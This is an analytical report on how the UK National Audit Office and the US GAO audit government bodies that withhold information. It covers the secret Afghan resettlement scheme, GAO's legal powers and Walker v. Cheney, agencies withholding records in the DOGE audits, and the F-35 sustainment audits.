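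The Information Commissioner's experience differed from the auditor's because the law sets a deadline for reporting a serious data breach, whereas no similar rule obliged the MoD to tell the auditor about a large new liability. Even so, the Commissioner decided that he could not run an independent investigation at that time, because of the court order and because much of the material was classified Secret or Top Secret. Instead, he oversaw the MoD's internal investigation and suggested lines of inquiry. An outside body therefore needs cleared staff and freedom to investigate as well as early notice.

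### What the secrecy did to the accounts

When the NAO examined the scheme in July and August 2025, it could not establish what the scheme had cost. The MoD had mixed the spending with the costs of its other Afghan schemes, and said it did this to comply with the court order. The MoD could only estimate that the government had spent about £400 million and would spend another £450 million. The estimate assumed a cost of £128,000 for each person resettled, of which the MoD would pay £53,000. The NAO wrote that the MoD had not given it enough evidence to be confident that these figures were complete and accurate.

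Williams also told the committee that a chartered flight or a temporary home costs the same whichever scheme a family comes under, so the MoD would have had to divide up many shared costs anyway. That is a fair point about the flights, but it does not explain why nobody marked each case in a restricted ledger, which would have let the MoD divide the costs later using records instead of assumptions. The intelligence agencies keep full accounts without publishing them, so the MoD could presumably have done the same for one scheme. When asked whether the MoD could have recorded the information differently, Williams said, "Yes, I suppose so."

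The published estimates can mislead readers about how much money escaped scrutiny. The £850 million covers only the secret scheme and excludes legal costs and compensation. Williams put the eventual cost of all the government's Afghan resettlement schemes at around double £2.7 billion, but many of the people they cover would have come to Britain even without the leak. The Independent reported that in October 2024 ministers had approved a £7 billion plan to move around 36,000 people, most of them affected by the leak. Much of the difference between these figures comes from the different groups of people included.

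Even the number of people in the secret scheme was uncertain. In July 2025 the MoD estimated that 7,355 people were eligible, but the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Afghan resettlement schemes* (2026) gives a revised figure of 4,926. The MoD attributed the fall mainly to people since found eligible under ARAP. Resettling them will still cost money, but the leak accounts for less of that spending than the first estimate implied.

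The secrecy also affected the audit opinion. The accounting standard for departments requires them to record a provision, an amount set aside for a future cost, when a past event has created an obligation they will probably have to pay. The MoD had recorded its Afghan resettlement costs only as it paid them and had not considered whether it needed a provision. The National Audit Office's *Spending watchdog issues qualified opinions on Ministry of Defence accounts* reports that Davies later found the 2023–24 accounts had understated provisions by £2.56 billion. The MoD had to restate those accounts. Davies qualified his opinion on the lawfulness of the spending in the 2024–25 accounts because Parliament had not properly authorised the expenditure.

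The £2.56 billion also includes claims for personal injuries such as hearing loss, and the Afghan part covers ARAP, which was public from the start, so the super-injunction cannot explain the whole figure. The MoD could have made the same accounting mistake without any secrecy. But because nobody had told the NAO about the secret scheme, its auditors could not challenge how the MoD accounted for it in the 2023–24 audit. Fully briefed auditors would have had a good chance of finding the error a year earlier.

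### What has changed since 2025

The NAO's first report on the scheme appeared in September 2025, less than two months after the court lifted its order. It gave the facts without judging how well the MoD had managed the scheme. The Public Accounts Committee took evidence within days and reported in November. In *Afghan data breach*, the committee's chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, called the decision to tell a single NAO director "frankly chaotic". The committee asked the MoD and the Treasury to agree a protocol with the Comptroller and Auditor General for any future super-injunction, and asked the Treasury to issue new guidance to accounting officers.

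In its 2026 letter to accounting officers, *Injunctions and information sharing*, the UK government said that a department seeking an injunction should ask the court to let it share information with the Comptroller and Auditor General where the statutory audit requires it. The letter also records that he and the Public Accounts Committee expect departments to inform him of any matter with "potential material financial consequences".

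This should prevent a repeat of the most obvious failure, since officials can no longer easily claim that a court order prevented disclosure. It helps less when a secret appears to involve little money, because the department still decides what could be material. In 2024 Williams thought the accounts contained nothing material that Davies needed to know. A financial test may also miss a dangerous fault in a machine, because the fault can cost almost nothing until it causes an accident.

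Parliament has made less progress with its own arrangements. Clifton-Brown told Williams at the hearing that other MoD matters were getting no parliamentary scrutiny. The committee wants a special parliamentary body to examine the most sensitive defence spending, especially on nuclear weapons. Williams said the government was considering the idea at the highest level, but the committee said in its November report that this was moving far too slowly.

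The House of Commons Defence Committee published its own inquiry, *Shifting heaven and earth?*, in July 2026. The report described a preventable leak followed by prolonged secrecy and weak accountability, according to Civil Service World's *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find*. The committee's chair, Tan Dhesi, complained that officials had used secrecy as a shield in areas "far removed from sensitive operations". The MoD replied that it had improved its data protection, casework and programme governance. These improvements would make another leak less likely but would not help an auditor find out about one.

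Dhesi's complaint is mostly fair, though he understates the difficulty. The names of people whom the Taliban might kill are clearly sensitive. The number of flights, the cost of temporary housing and the way the MoD recorded both were ordinary administrative matters, but they became secret when the whole scheme did.

### Arrangements in other countries

Other countries divide this work differently. In 1996 SIGMA, a joint programme of the OECD and the European Union, compared how the audit institutions of France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom handle secret subjects. *The Audit of Secret and Politically Sensitive Subjects* describes how the institutions differ in mandate, composition and practice, and links these differences to how they operate. A method that suits the British auditor-general may therefore not transfer easily to the French court of audit.

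In Australia, the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security (PJCIS) reviews the administration and expenditure of six intelligence agencies every year. In December 2025 the PJCIS (2025) reported that it was satisfied with how the agencies had managed their budgets and sought value for money in the 2023–24 financial year. The review involves more legislators than the British practice of making the accounts available to one committee chair. But it is a review by politicians, not an audit, and people outside the committee have to take its conclusions largely on trust.

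### Full access, a few named people, or exclusion

These arrangements fall roughly into three kinds. The first is full access with restricted reporting, in which auditors see everything they need but only a few people may read the result. Britain's intelligence accounts are the clearest example. The extra risk of a leak is small, because the auditors have clearances and work under the same rules as the agency's staff. But only ministers, the chair of one committee and the members of another can press a stubborn agency to change. Still, a trained team has checked the figures, and a later inquiry will have records to work from.

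Restricting access to a few named people protects the secret better, but it can easily leave them unable to act on what they know. An auditor normally relies on colleagues who understand pensions, software or contract law, and on a superior who can take a dispute to the head of the department. The NAO's audit director could turn to none of them after the MoD told her to keep the matter to herself. The Speaker and the opposition's defence spokesman had more authority than she did, but auditing the scheme was not their job. If the government limits access this tightly, the group should include the person who signs the audit opinion and enough specialists to test the department's account. Otherwise, officials can claim to have briefed the auditors even though no audit took place.

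Exclusion keeps the auditor out altogether, as the CIA has done with GAO since 1962 and the MoD did with Davies until July 2025. It removes the risk that the auditor will leak the secret, which was probably never large, but it can also leave the department's own assumptions unchallenged for a long time. In January 2025 the MoD asked Paul Rimmer to review its response to the Afghan leak. He concluded in June that merely appearing in the data was unlikely to make someone a target, and that the secret scheme was a very large response to a possibly limited additional risk. His conclusion led the Defence Secretary to close the scheme and ask the court to lift its order. Rimmer had evidence in 2025 that nobody had in 2023, so an auditor might not have reached the same view at the start. But an auditor could have asked in 2024 when the MoD had last checked its estimate of the threat, and whether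 that estimate still justified the scheme's cost.

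## What can an audit office do when government refuses it information?

In the Afghan case the auditor did not know what to ask for, but in other disputes the auditors know which records they want and the agency refuses to hand them over. GAO has had the power to sue such an agency since 1980. It first used that power in 2002, against the Vice President, and lost.

### Demand, report and lawsuit

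Section 716(b) of title 31 of the U.S. Code sets out the procedure. If an agency does not produce a record within a "reasonable time", the Comptroller General may write to the head of the agency, stating the legal authority and reason for the inspection. The head must reply within 20 days, describing the record and explaining why the agency is withholding it. If GAO still has not seen the record after those 20 days, the Comptroller General may file a report with the President, the Attorney General, the head of the agency, Congress and the director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that prepares the budget and supervises the agencies. After another 20 days, the Comptroller General may sue in the federal district court in Washington. If the head of the agency disobeys a court order to produce the record, the court can punish the disobedience as contempt.

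The dispute could therefore reach court about 40 days after the written demand. In practice it takes much longer, because GAO usually negotiates first and the law does not define a reasonable time. Every step is also optional, because under the law the Comptroller General "may" demand, report and sue.

Under a separate rule for companies, GAO can subpoena a contractor's records if it has a right to them by law or by agreement, and can go to court if the contractor refuses.

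Besides its exception for foreign intelligence, section 716(d) rules out a lawsuit or subpoena for records that another statute specifically exempts from disclosure to GAO. It also lets the President or the OMB director block a suit with a certificate, which must reach the Comptroller General and Congress by the 20th day after GAO's report. The certificate must state that the agency could withhold the record under exemption 5 or 7 of the Freedom of Information Act and that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to impair substantially the operations of the Government", and it must include a complete explanation. Exemption 5 mainly covers internal advice and legal papers, and exemption 7 covers law enforcement records. Neither the President nor the director may delegate the decision.

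These grounds apply much more readily to a memo in which officials debate options than to a test result, because exemption 5 generally does not protect plain facts. But section 716 does not specify whether a court can review the certificate, so an OMB director who applied the exemptions too broadly might face only complaints from Congress.

A dispute over United Nations peacekeeping shows how the procedure worked when agencies took it seriously. In November 2000 GAO sent written demands to the State Department, the Department of Defense and the National Security Council for records of how the government approved peacekeeping operations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Walker v. Cheney*, the State Department negotiated and gave GAO reasonable access, while the Department of Defense settled only after GAO had filed its report. The National Security Council refused, and the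 OMB director signed a certificate that ended the matter. GAO never went to court, but the possibility of a lawsuit probably got it two of the three sets of records.

### Walker v. Cheney

In January 2001 President George W. Bush set up a task force on energy policy, chaired by Vice President Dick Cheney. Representatives Henry Waxman and John Dingell cited reports that selected outsiders were attending its meetings, and asked GAO to investigate. Cheney refused to tell GAO who had attended. He argued that GAO had no authority to investigate the task force, and that the request would be unconstitutional even if it did. GAO sent a written demand in July 2001. In its August report to Congress, it dropped its request for minutes and notes and asked instead for names, dates, subjects and costs. It sued in February 2002.

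In December 2002, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the suit, *Walker v. Cheney*, without deciding whether GAO had a right to the information. It ruled that David Walker, then Comptroller General, lacked standing, the constitutional requirement that a plaintiff in federal court must have suffered a concrete injury. Walker had lost nothing personally, and his interest came entirely from his office, which he held as an agent of Congress.

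The court then considered whether Congress itself had been injured. It found the harm too vague, because the missing names affected only the general work of making laws and overseeing the government, and affected every member equally. Earlier decisions had allowed a house or committee to sue for information, but here no house or committee had issued a subpoena for the records or authorised the suit. The court did not accept the 1980 law's general power to sue as a substitute.

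*Flaws in the District Court Decision in GAO’s Lawsuit*, a critique of the ruling, points out that the Attorney General's interest in enforcing criminal law is just as "institutional" as GAO's interest in its records, yet nobody doubts that the Attorney General can go to court. This is a good objection to the court's language but a weaker one to its result, because the Attorney General belongs to the executive branch, which is constitutionally responsible for enforcing the law, while the Comptroller General works for Congress. The court had a stronger argument when it noted that two members of the House had wanted the names but Congress as a body had not asked for them. Even so, section 716 does not make GAO's right to records depend on a subpoena, and the ruling came close to adding that condition.

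GAO announced in February 2003 that it would not appeal the ruling, since an appeal would take years. It maintained that the ruling applied only to the unusual facts of the case and did not affect agencies' duty to provide information. The Congressional Research Service was less sure that the ruling was so narrow. If it covered only the President and the Vice President, it would do GAO little harm, because most of GAO's audits concern agencies. If it also covered agencies, it could leave section 716 without force against the executive branch, and agencies would have less reason to negotiate. The ruling did not appear to weaken GAO's power over private companies, which matters for weapons programmes because contractors hold many of the technical records.

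### What the 2017 law changed

Congress responded to the court in the *GAO Access and Oversight Act of 2017*. The act added a paragraph to section 716 that authorises the Comptroller General to obtain the records he or she needs, "including through the bringing of civil actions". It also tells courts to recognise the "continuing force and effect" of this authorisation until Congress repeals it. That phrase addresses the court's doubt in 2002 that the Congress then sitting had approved the lawsuit. In the House debate (Congressional Record, 2017), Representative Lacy Clay said the bill would explicitly give GAO standing to sue. Most other speakers discussed a database of newly hired workers, which the act also opened to GAO.

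The act clearly strengthens GAO's position, though Clay was probably too confident. Congress can authorise a lawsuit, but the Constitution requires a concrete injury, and a court could still decide that GAO has suffered none. The act also did not change section 716(d), so the OMB director can still sign a certificate. No court appears to have ruled on the new paragraph.

A recent suggestion by the Supreme Court may help GAO. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 restricts a president's power to withhold money that Congress has approved, and it allows the Comptroller General to sue to have the money released. *Lawmakers Launch Bipartisan Process to Select New GAO Head* (Morley, 2025) reports that the court suggested the Comptroller General may be the only person with standing to sue under that law. The suggestion concerns money, not records, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the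 Comptroller General can never suffer an injury a court would recognise.

### The DOGE audits

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created by executive order in January 2025, put teams into federal agencies to cut costs and modernise software. The order required agencies to give DOGE full and prompt access to their unclassified records and computer systems. Members of Congress worried about what the teams might see, copy or change, and asked GAO to find out.

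GAO's *DOGE* (2026), published on 29 September, reports on an audit of six agencies that ran from March 2025 to September 2026. Four agencies reported that their DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems in all, but gave too little detail for GAO to determine the extent of that access. The other two did not identify the systems. Three agencies provided limited documents on security controls, such as training and background checks, and the other three provided nothing. The table combines GAO's summary with the reasons given in FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*.

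| Agency | Systems the DOGE team could use | Evidence on security controls | Reason for withholding the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Partial answer | Security training for four team members | Litigation or the nature of the information; burden |
| Department of Education | Partial answer | Signed rules of behaviour for five of six members | Litigation or the nature of the information |
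| Securities and Exchange Commission | Partial answer | One background check under way, one from 2017 | Litigation or the nature of the information |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | Partial answer | None | GAO lacked authority |
| Small Business Administration | Not identified | None | No explanation |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Not identified | None | None reported |

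GAO's right to records under section 716 does not depend on who suggested the work. NOAA's general counsel argued that GAO could not conduct an audit at the request of a committee's ranking member, its most senior member from the minority party. This argument has some basis, because the law on GAO's evaluations mentions requests from committees and not from individual members. But the same law lets the Comptroller General start an evaluation on his or her own initiative.

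Agencies also cited pending litigation and inconvenience, but neither is among the grounds in section 716(d). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau called the audit a "fishing expedition", according to MeriTalk's *GAO*, but an audit of who could use a system must cover every user, and it would be worth little if the agency chose the names. GAO replied that the agencies' reasons did not diminish its statutory right, that it had routinely obtained such information from these and other agencies for cybersecurity audits, and that it kept what it received as confidential as the agency had to.

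Secrecy explains very little of this, because GAO was asking mostly for unclassified records, such as lists of users, training certificates and signed forms. A signature on a form is not sensitive, though some unclassified details of computer security are.

The most serious gap concerns security and privacy incidents. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission told GAO that they had found none involving their DOGE teams. This may well be true, but GAO could not verify it because neither agency gave it access to the systems that record incidents and users' activity.

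Better records let GAO do more in two other DOGE audits, both published in April 2026. At the Treasury bureau that makes federal payments, GAO found that a DOGE employee had sent payment information to another agency's team without encrypting it or getting approval. GAO traced the lapse to controls that the bureau had not fully put in place, and made six recommendations, none of which the bureau had carried out by September.

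On 14 April 2025, a member of the National Labor Relations Board's computer staff told Congress that DOGE employees had arrived in March and unlawfully entered the board's case files. GAO checked the logs and found no sign-ins by DOGE staff between 16 April and 25 July. This did not test the allegation, because the period GAO checked began after the alleged entry. The board's inspector general was investigating the earlier period.

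In August 2026 GAO reported on the ethics training and financial disclosures of DOGE staff. Ten of the 25 agencies it asked for records supplied them too late or not at all, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Says Missing Records Obscure DOGE Ethics, Disclosure Compliance*. The Executive Office of the President said its DOGE staff got the same training as its other staff, but did not respond when GAO asked to see the records.

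### Money and staff

An agency can ignore GAO more easily when GAO is short of staff, and GAO's staffing depends on funding from Congress. GAO avoided a proposed 40 percent budget cut and kept its funding roughly flat, but it lost almost 200 employees after the budget fight, according to FedScoop's *GAO’s IT division has been ‘hard hit’ by departures*. Orice Williams Brown, the acting Comptroller General, told a House subcommittee that the information technology group was particularly badly affected and that some audits might start later. GAO requested $860 million for fiscal year 2027, 5.9 percent more than the year before, to pay for 4.2 percent fewer staff.

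Political pressure can change how an audit office writes its reports, even without a budget cut. In 1965 a House committee held a hearing at the request of government contractors, who complained that GAO used inflammatory terms such as "overcharge". The New Republic opinion piece *Russell Vought’s Plan to Wreck the GAO for the Next 15 Years* traces the bland language of GAO's reports to that hearing.

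In 2025 the White House tried to place a DOGE team inside GAO, which refused, saying it belongs to the legislative branch. *Senate and Trump on a collision course* (Colorado Politics, 2025) reports that Russell Vought, the OMB director, said GAO "shouldn't exist" and told agencies to treat its reports and legal opinions as "non-binding". Agencies can indeed reject GAO's recommendations, but a statute requires them to give it information. Vought is also the only official besides the President who can sign a certificate to stop GAO from suing.

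### The Ueland nomination

Gene Dodaro's 15-year term as Comptroller General ended in December 2025, and Brown took over as acting head. On 16 November 2026 Trump nominated Eric Ueland, Vought's deputy for management, to succeed Dodaro. The Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee held a hearing three days later and approved him on 1 December in a party-line vote of 8 to 7. The full Senate had not yet voted in early December. Thom Tillis, a Republican, had refused to let his party's leaders include Ueland in a group of nominees for quick approval.

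Ueland's supporters point to his more than two decades of work in Congress and the executive branch. Senator James Lankford told Politico that Ueland is a "straightforward, fair person" who understands how agencies operate, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Who is Eric Ueland, Trump’s nominee for comptroller general?*. Ueland promised to be nonpartisan and said he was not "a plant, a stooge, a lackey for anybody". He also said that GAO should exist and promised to consult its lawyers about staying out of cases that involve his former work.

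Ueland's critics object mainly to his current job at OMB. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, said at the hearing that OMB had refused to cooperate with several GAO audits while Ueland was helping to run it, according to FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’*. GAO has also found 12 cases in which OMB broke the Impoundment Control Act. IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say* (2026) reports that Ueland chose not to read these findings to avoid prejudging them, and wrote that he was "not conversant" with the legal questions. This is an odd defence, because the findings were public and a senior manager at OMB had good reason to read findings about his own office.

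An open letter from 540 former GAO employees argues that if one party regards GAO's head as partisan, it can easily dismiss even the strongest evidence. This would hurt GAO even if Ueland were perfectly fair. The critics have the better case overall, because the Comptroller General alone decides whether to use the powers in section 716, and most of the agencies now refusing GAO belong to the administration Ueland serves. He could leave those powers unused for his whole 15-year term without breaking any law. But Bobby Kogan of the Center for American Progress, cited in Talking Points Memo's *GAOing Very Strongly*, notes that Democrats could remove him in 2029 if they then held the presidency and both houses of Congress.

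The two sides also disagree about how Ueland became the nominee. By law, a commission of ten congressional leaders and committee members recommends at least three candidates to the President. The search before Dodaro's appointment in 2010 lasted a year and included interviews with 13 applicants. In December 2025, Morley said another bipartisan search was about to begin, and Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate committee, said it would be a mistake to choose someone "real active in political processes".

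A year later Peters said that the commission had never met to discuss candidates. FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote* reports that Paul largely avoided the point. Both men had seats on the commission, so Paul could have corrected Peters if he was wrong. Dodaro and Walker wrote that Paul had asked for names to come to him rather than through the commission, while Paul indicated to reporters that the White House had asked him to advance Ueland. Lankford thought that the White House had followed the letter of the law but was less sure about its spirit, according to WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'*. It is fairly clear that the commission did not do its usual work. The main disagreement is over whether the President may nominate someone without its list.

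### The British alternative

The National Audit Act 1983 gives the Comptroller and Auditor General a right to documents but sets no timetable for demanding them, reporting a refusal and suing. When a department does not produce what he needs, he relies mostly on a qualified audit opinion and a public hearing.

The UK's Comptroller and Auditor General can qualify his opinion on a department's accounts on his own authority, as he did with the Ministry of Defence's accounts for 2024–25. No minister can block this by issuing a certificate, and he does not have to show a court that he has suffered an injury. But he still does not get the missing document, and the opinion covers only the accounts, so a department could withhold a missile's test results and still receive a clean opinion.

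The Public Accounts Committee questions the department's accounting officer by name at a public hearing. This can be uncomfortable, as it was for David Williams over the Afghan scheme, but the committee can ask only about matters it has heard of.

American committees can also question officials and subpoena documents, but the majority party usually decides whether they do. The members of Congress who requested the September 2026 DOGE audit were minority Democrats, so they could complain about the refusals but not compel answers. In Britain the chair of the Public Accounts Committee comes by convention from the opposition, so a government cannot as easily keep an awkward subject off the agenda. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, when their committees will be able to subpoena the records the agencies withheld from GAO. A subpoena would also help GAO in court, since the judge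 in *Walker v. Cheney* counted the lack of one against GAO.

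## What did audits of the F-35 find, and what could they not see?

GAO had much better access in its audits of the F-35 fighter than in the DOGE audits. Officials gave it contracts, readiness figures and payment records, and the manufacturers agreed to interviews. The gaps in its evidence came mostly from poor government records and from technical information that the manufacturers had kept.

Lockheed Martin builds the F-35, a stealth aircraft, in three versions. The F-35A uses ordinary runways, the F-35B can take off from a short runway and land vertically, and the F-35C flies from aircraft carriers with catapults. American forces have more than 800 F-35s and plan to buy about 1,700 more by the mid-2040s. According to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), the Department of Defense expects to spend $1.6 trillion on sustainment, which means operating, maintaining and repairing its F-35s over their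 lifetime. The F-35 Joint Program Office manages the programme for the United States, seven partner countries including Britain, and other foreign buyers.

The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2022 requires GAO to review F-35 sustainment every year, so GAO can follow the same measures over time without waiting for a committee to request a review. Officials also cannot argue, as NOAA's general counsel did in the DOGE audit, that the request came from the wrong member of Congress.

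### Falling readiness

GAO's auditors worked on the 2026 report from January 2025 to June 2026. They analysed readiness figures for fiscal years 2020 to 2025 and read the four sustainment contracts that the Joint Program Office had signed with Lockheed Martin for those years. They also interviewed officials from the office and the three services, as well as staff of Lockheed Martin and the engine maker, Pratt & Whitney. They tested the data for gaps, outliers and obvious errors and asked officials how reliable the figures were, but they did not inspect aircraft.

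The mission capable rate is the share of time an aircraft can fly and perform at least one of its missions. For the American F-35 fleet, it fell from 67 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 percent in 2025. The full mission capable rate, the share of time an aircraft can perform all of its missions, fell from 38 percent to 25 percent. The annual cost of operating and supporting the fleet rose from $4.3 billion in 2021 to $6.2 billion in 2024, mainly because the services received more aircraft.

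The drop in 2025 probably exaggerates how much the older aircraft deteriorated. Air Force officials told GAO that the programme had accepted new aircraft that could not yet perform missions because their software was late, and these aircraft pulled the rate down. But the Air Force's full mission capable rate had already fallen from 54 percent in 2020 to 36 percent in 2024. The rates also cover only aircraft held by operating units, so aircraft sent away for major repairs do not lower them.

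In 2024 the Joint Program Office did its own study of the causes and blamed a shortage of spare parts, slow repairs, corrosion, and years of buying new aircraft before building the capacity to repair them. GAO had reported in 2019 that the programme was not planning to buy enough parts.

The office started a recovery plan in June 2025 to reach a mission capable rate of 80 percent and a full mission capable rate of 65 percent by 2030. It requires $13.7 billion more than the services had planned to spend through fiscal year 2031. Only about $2.2 billion of this pays for what officials call the "reset". Most of the rest covers sustainment costs that the services had not budgeted for.

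GAO called the plan a positive step but doubted that the office had prepared for things to go wrong. A Lockheed Martin study had identified 48 parts that suppliers could not make fast enough. Navy and Marine Corps officials said other priorities might limit what they could pay. The office estimated that providing only two thirds of the money would reduce the improvement in the mission capable rate by about 14 percentage points. It had no formal plans for handling these risks, and its officials said it was more efficient to deal with problems as they arose. That is a weak approach for a plan whose elements depend on one another, especially as sustainment funding for fiscal year 2026 was already about $2 billion short.

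### Fees for aircraft that were not ready

The most striking finding concerns the incentive fees that the Joint Program Office paid Lockheed Martin. The sustainment contracts for 2020 to 2023 offered these fees, on top of the ordinary payment, if the full mission capable rate reached certain levels. The table uses published GAO data to compare those levels for 2023 with the rates the services wanted and the rates they achieved.

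| Full mission capable rate, 2023 | F-35A (Air Force) | F-35B (Marine Corps) |
|---|---|---|
| Level the service wanted | 72% | 75% |
| Lowest level the service would accept | 64% | 60% |
| Level at which Lockheed Martin began to earn a fee | 52% | 24.5% |
| Actual rate, lowest and highest quarter | 31.4% to 38.0% | 13.6% to 18.8% |
| Rate after adjustment, lowest and highest quarter | 37.3% to 43.6% | 26.4% to 38.2% |
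| Quarters in which the adjusted rate earned a fee | None | All four |

Lockheed Martin could thus earn a fee for the F-35B when the aircraft were fully ready less than 25 percent of the time. The actual rate in the last quarter of 2023 was even lower, at 18.8 percent. The company and the Joint Program Office then adjusted it to 38.2 percent, above the 36 percent needed for most of the fee.

The contract allowed these adjustments for causes outside the company's control, such as maintenance that the services had put off. GAO checked the paperwork and found that the reasons appeared valid. Penalising a supplier for its customer's delays would also be unfair. But once an adjustment has doubled the rate, the result no longer shows whether the aircraft are ready to fight, which is what the fee was meant to encourage.

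GAO examined 39 results, one for each version of the aircraft in each of 13 quarters. In 19 of them the adjustment moved Lockheed Martin into a higher fee band. The company collected over $55 million in fees for full mission capability from 2020 to 2023, and GAO estimated that it would have earned about $30 million at the unadjusted rates.

The total for those years, including fees for supplying parts, was over $114 million out of about $269 million available. Another $3 million followed in 2024. On its website, GAO puts the incentives paid since 2020 at "hundreds of millions", which is hard to reconcile with the figures in its report.

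The ordinary payments were far larger than the fees. The DoD Inspector General (2025) found that by July 2025 the department had paid Lockheed Martin $1.7 billion on a contract signed in June 2024, although the aircraft had not met the services' minimum readiness requirements. That money paid for parts and work, so it did not reward failure as the fees did. But the contract contained no measurable readiness requirement that the department could have enforced.

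Joint Program Office officials defended the low thresholds, telling GAO that Lockheed Martin had a strong negotiating position and would have considered the services' requirements impossible. This has some merit, since a bonus that starts at 75 percent will not motivate anyone when the rate is 15 percent. The office also raised the F-35A threshold from 40 percent in 2020 to 52 percent in 2023. But the aircraft's readiness fell over the same years, so the fee was not producing the improvement that would have justified a low starting point.

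The problem appears only when someone compares the readiness figures, which show a fleet in poor condition, with the contract, which lists targets that rose over time. Its full extent appears only in the records of the quarterly meetings at which the Joint Program Office and Lockheed Martin agreed the adjustments. Both had all of these documents, but they had also negotiated the terms. It took an outside body with a right to the same papers to compare them and publish the result.

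Readers cannot fully reproduce GAO's calculation because GAO left out details of the fees, which it treated as confidential commercial information. Public reports omit such information much as they omit controlled unclassified information.

The auditors also struggled with the office's records. They received three versions of the spreadsheet officials had used to calculate the fees, after pointing out errors in it. The office had also replaced the formula in the contract without recording the change. Defense News' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reports that officials said the original formula overstated Lockheed Martin's performance. The new one paid the company an estimated $3.7 million less. This favoured the taxpayer, but with records this poor, the office could as easily have missed an overpayment. GAO judged some of the documents too unreliable to calculate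 what each quarter's unadjusted fee would have been, so its figure of $30 million is an estimate.

The current contract, for 2025 to 2028, pays no fee for full mission capability. It rewards the supply of spare parts, which officials say Lockheed Martin can control better. That is reasonable, but the company also plans and manages much of the maintenance, and no fee now depends on how well it does so. The new targets are also easier than the office's own. The company can earn a fee when a lack of parts keeps between 24 and 38 percent of aircraft from performing all their missions, while the recovery plan's target is 15 percent. The Inspector General had recommended including measures in the contracts that support the services' requirements. The department disagreed, saying that the new measures were the most appropriate and that changing the contract would require lengthy negotiations.

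### Technical data that the government did not buy

Companies also kept technical data from the government for commercial reasons. Mechanics need this data, which includes drawings, repair instructions and details of how a part was made, to repair a modern aircraft. A government that buys an aircraft does not automatically buy all of the data or the right to use it. For the F-35, much of it remains with Lockheed Martin, Pratt & Whitney and their suppliers.

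A mechanic with a security clearance to work on the most secret parts of the aircraft may still lack the instructions for repairing them, because a company owns those instructions.

In 2023 GAO reported that a lack of technical data was holding back projects to let military mechanics do more of the maintenance. Many never started because the data cost too much or negotiations with the suppliers took too long. GAO also reported that the government provided the buildings and labour at the repair depots, while the prime contractor provided the management, guidance and parts. Defence officials said this arrangement limited their power over important decisions.

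In March 2025, GAO recommended that the department assess whether deployed mechanics had the authority and technical data they needed. In September, in a wider study of data rights, it reported that military mechanics lacked the data to repair significant corrosion on the F-35 without the contractor's help. It also cited an F-35 official who said that the programme might have rights to broad technical data but not to the detail that depot mechanics needed. GAO suggested that Congress consider clarifying how the department and its contractors should treat manufacturing data needed for maintenance. Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting such data, since their manufacturing methods are valuable to competitors, and GAO acknowledged that any change would have to take account of the industry.

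The department is partly to blame for its position. GAO warned in 2014 that data the government does not secure early may be unavailable or unaffordable later, when only one company can sell them. It recommended a long-term plan listing which data the government owned, which it needed and what they would cost. The department agreed, but as of 2026 it had not fully carried out the recommendation.

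These findings concern mechanics' lack of technical data, and GAO did not report that a company had refused such data to its auditors. But missing data probably limits audits too, because an agency cannot give auditors drawings it never received, and GAO cannot subpoena every record that contractors hold. This matters little when auditors count spare parts or compare fees with readiness. It would matter much more if they asked whether a repair was sound or a component had a design fault, since they might have to rely on the manufacturer's description of its own work.

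GAO also found that the department had no records of how many F-35 spare parts it had bought or where they all were. The government had decided in 2012 to own every part not installed on an aircraft, but it left contractors to manage the parts and made no plan to track them. Through fiscal year 2025, the Joint Program Office's inventories covered only items worth more than $1 million. During 2026 its officials were visiting sites to count parts, but they were using data from the contractors. The office had not enforced a clause that required the contractor to identify government property in its possession and supply data on it. The recovery plan includes $7.3 billion for parts and repair material, and without a reliable inventory the office may buy parts that the government already owns.

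### The British audit

In June 2025, Britain had 37 F-35Bs in service and had ordered 48. The National Audit Office's *The UK's F-35 capability* (2025) reported that the Ministry of Defence's published whole-life cost estimate of £18.76 billion assumed only 48 aircraft, which would leave service in 2048. The government had publicly committed to buying 138, and its policy was to fly them until 2069.

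After the NAO raised the matter, the MoD calculated the cost of equipment and support under the actual policy at just under £57 billion. The MoD called this estimate pessimistic and had not yet fully checked it. The NAO added £14 billion for personnel, fuel, infrastructure and similar costs, bringing the total to £71 billion.

The NAO's press notice, *MoD must address deficiencies in F-35 fighter jet programme*, compares £18.76 billion with £71 billion. About £38 billion of the difference comes from counting more aircraft over a longer period, and the other £14 billion from costs that the MoD does not include in its programme totals. The comparison could easily mislead a reader into thinking that the price had almost quadrupled. *Delays and shortages in UK's F-35 jet fleet, watchdog says* reports that the MoD told the BBC the programme was within its "approved budget". This was true, because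 the MoD had approved £11.6 billion for the first 48 aircraft and their support up to 2028, and had spent £9.35 billion of it by March 2025.

Both sides were therefore quoting accurate figures, but the NAO's was much more useful to anyone deciding whether Britain could afford 138 aircraft. The NAO obtained it by noticing that the published forecast did not match the policy and getting the MoD to make the missing calculation. Costs had also risen. The MoD's 2013 business case claimed that the F-35 would cost about the same as, or less than, older fighters such as the Typhoon, but the NAO concluded that this was proving over-optimistic.

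The NAO published less about readiness than GAO did. It reported that in 2024 the British fleet achieved about half of the MoD's target for the mission capable rate and about a third of the target for the full mission capable rate, but it withheld the percentages on national security grounds. GAO publishes the exact rates for the US Marine Corps, which flies the same version. Britain has more reason for caution because it has only 37 aircraft, and a percentage would reveal roughly how many could fly on a given day. However, the NAO also compared the British rates with those of the worldwide F-35B fleet, which is mostly American, so a reader with both reports can roughly estimate the British rates. The published fractions were enough to show Parliament that the problem was serious.

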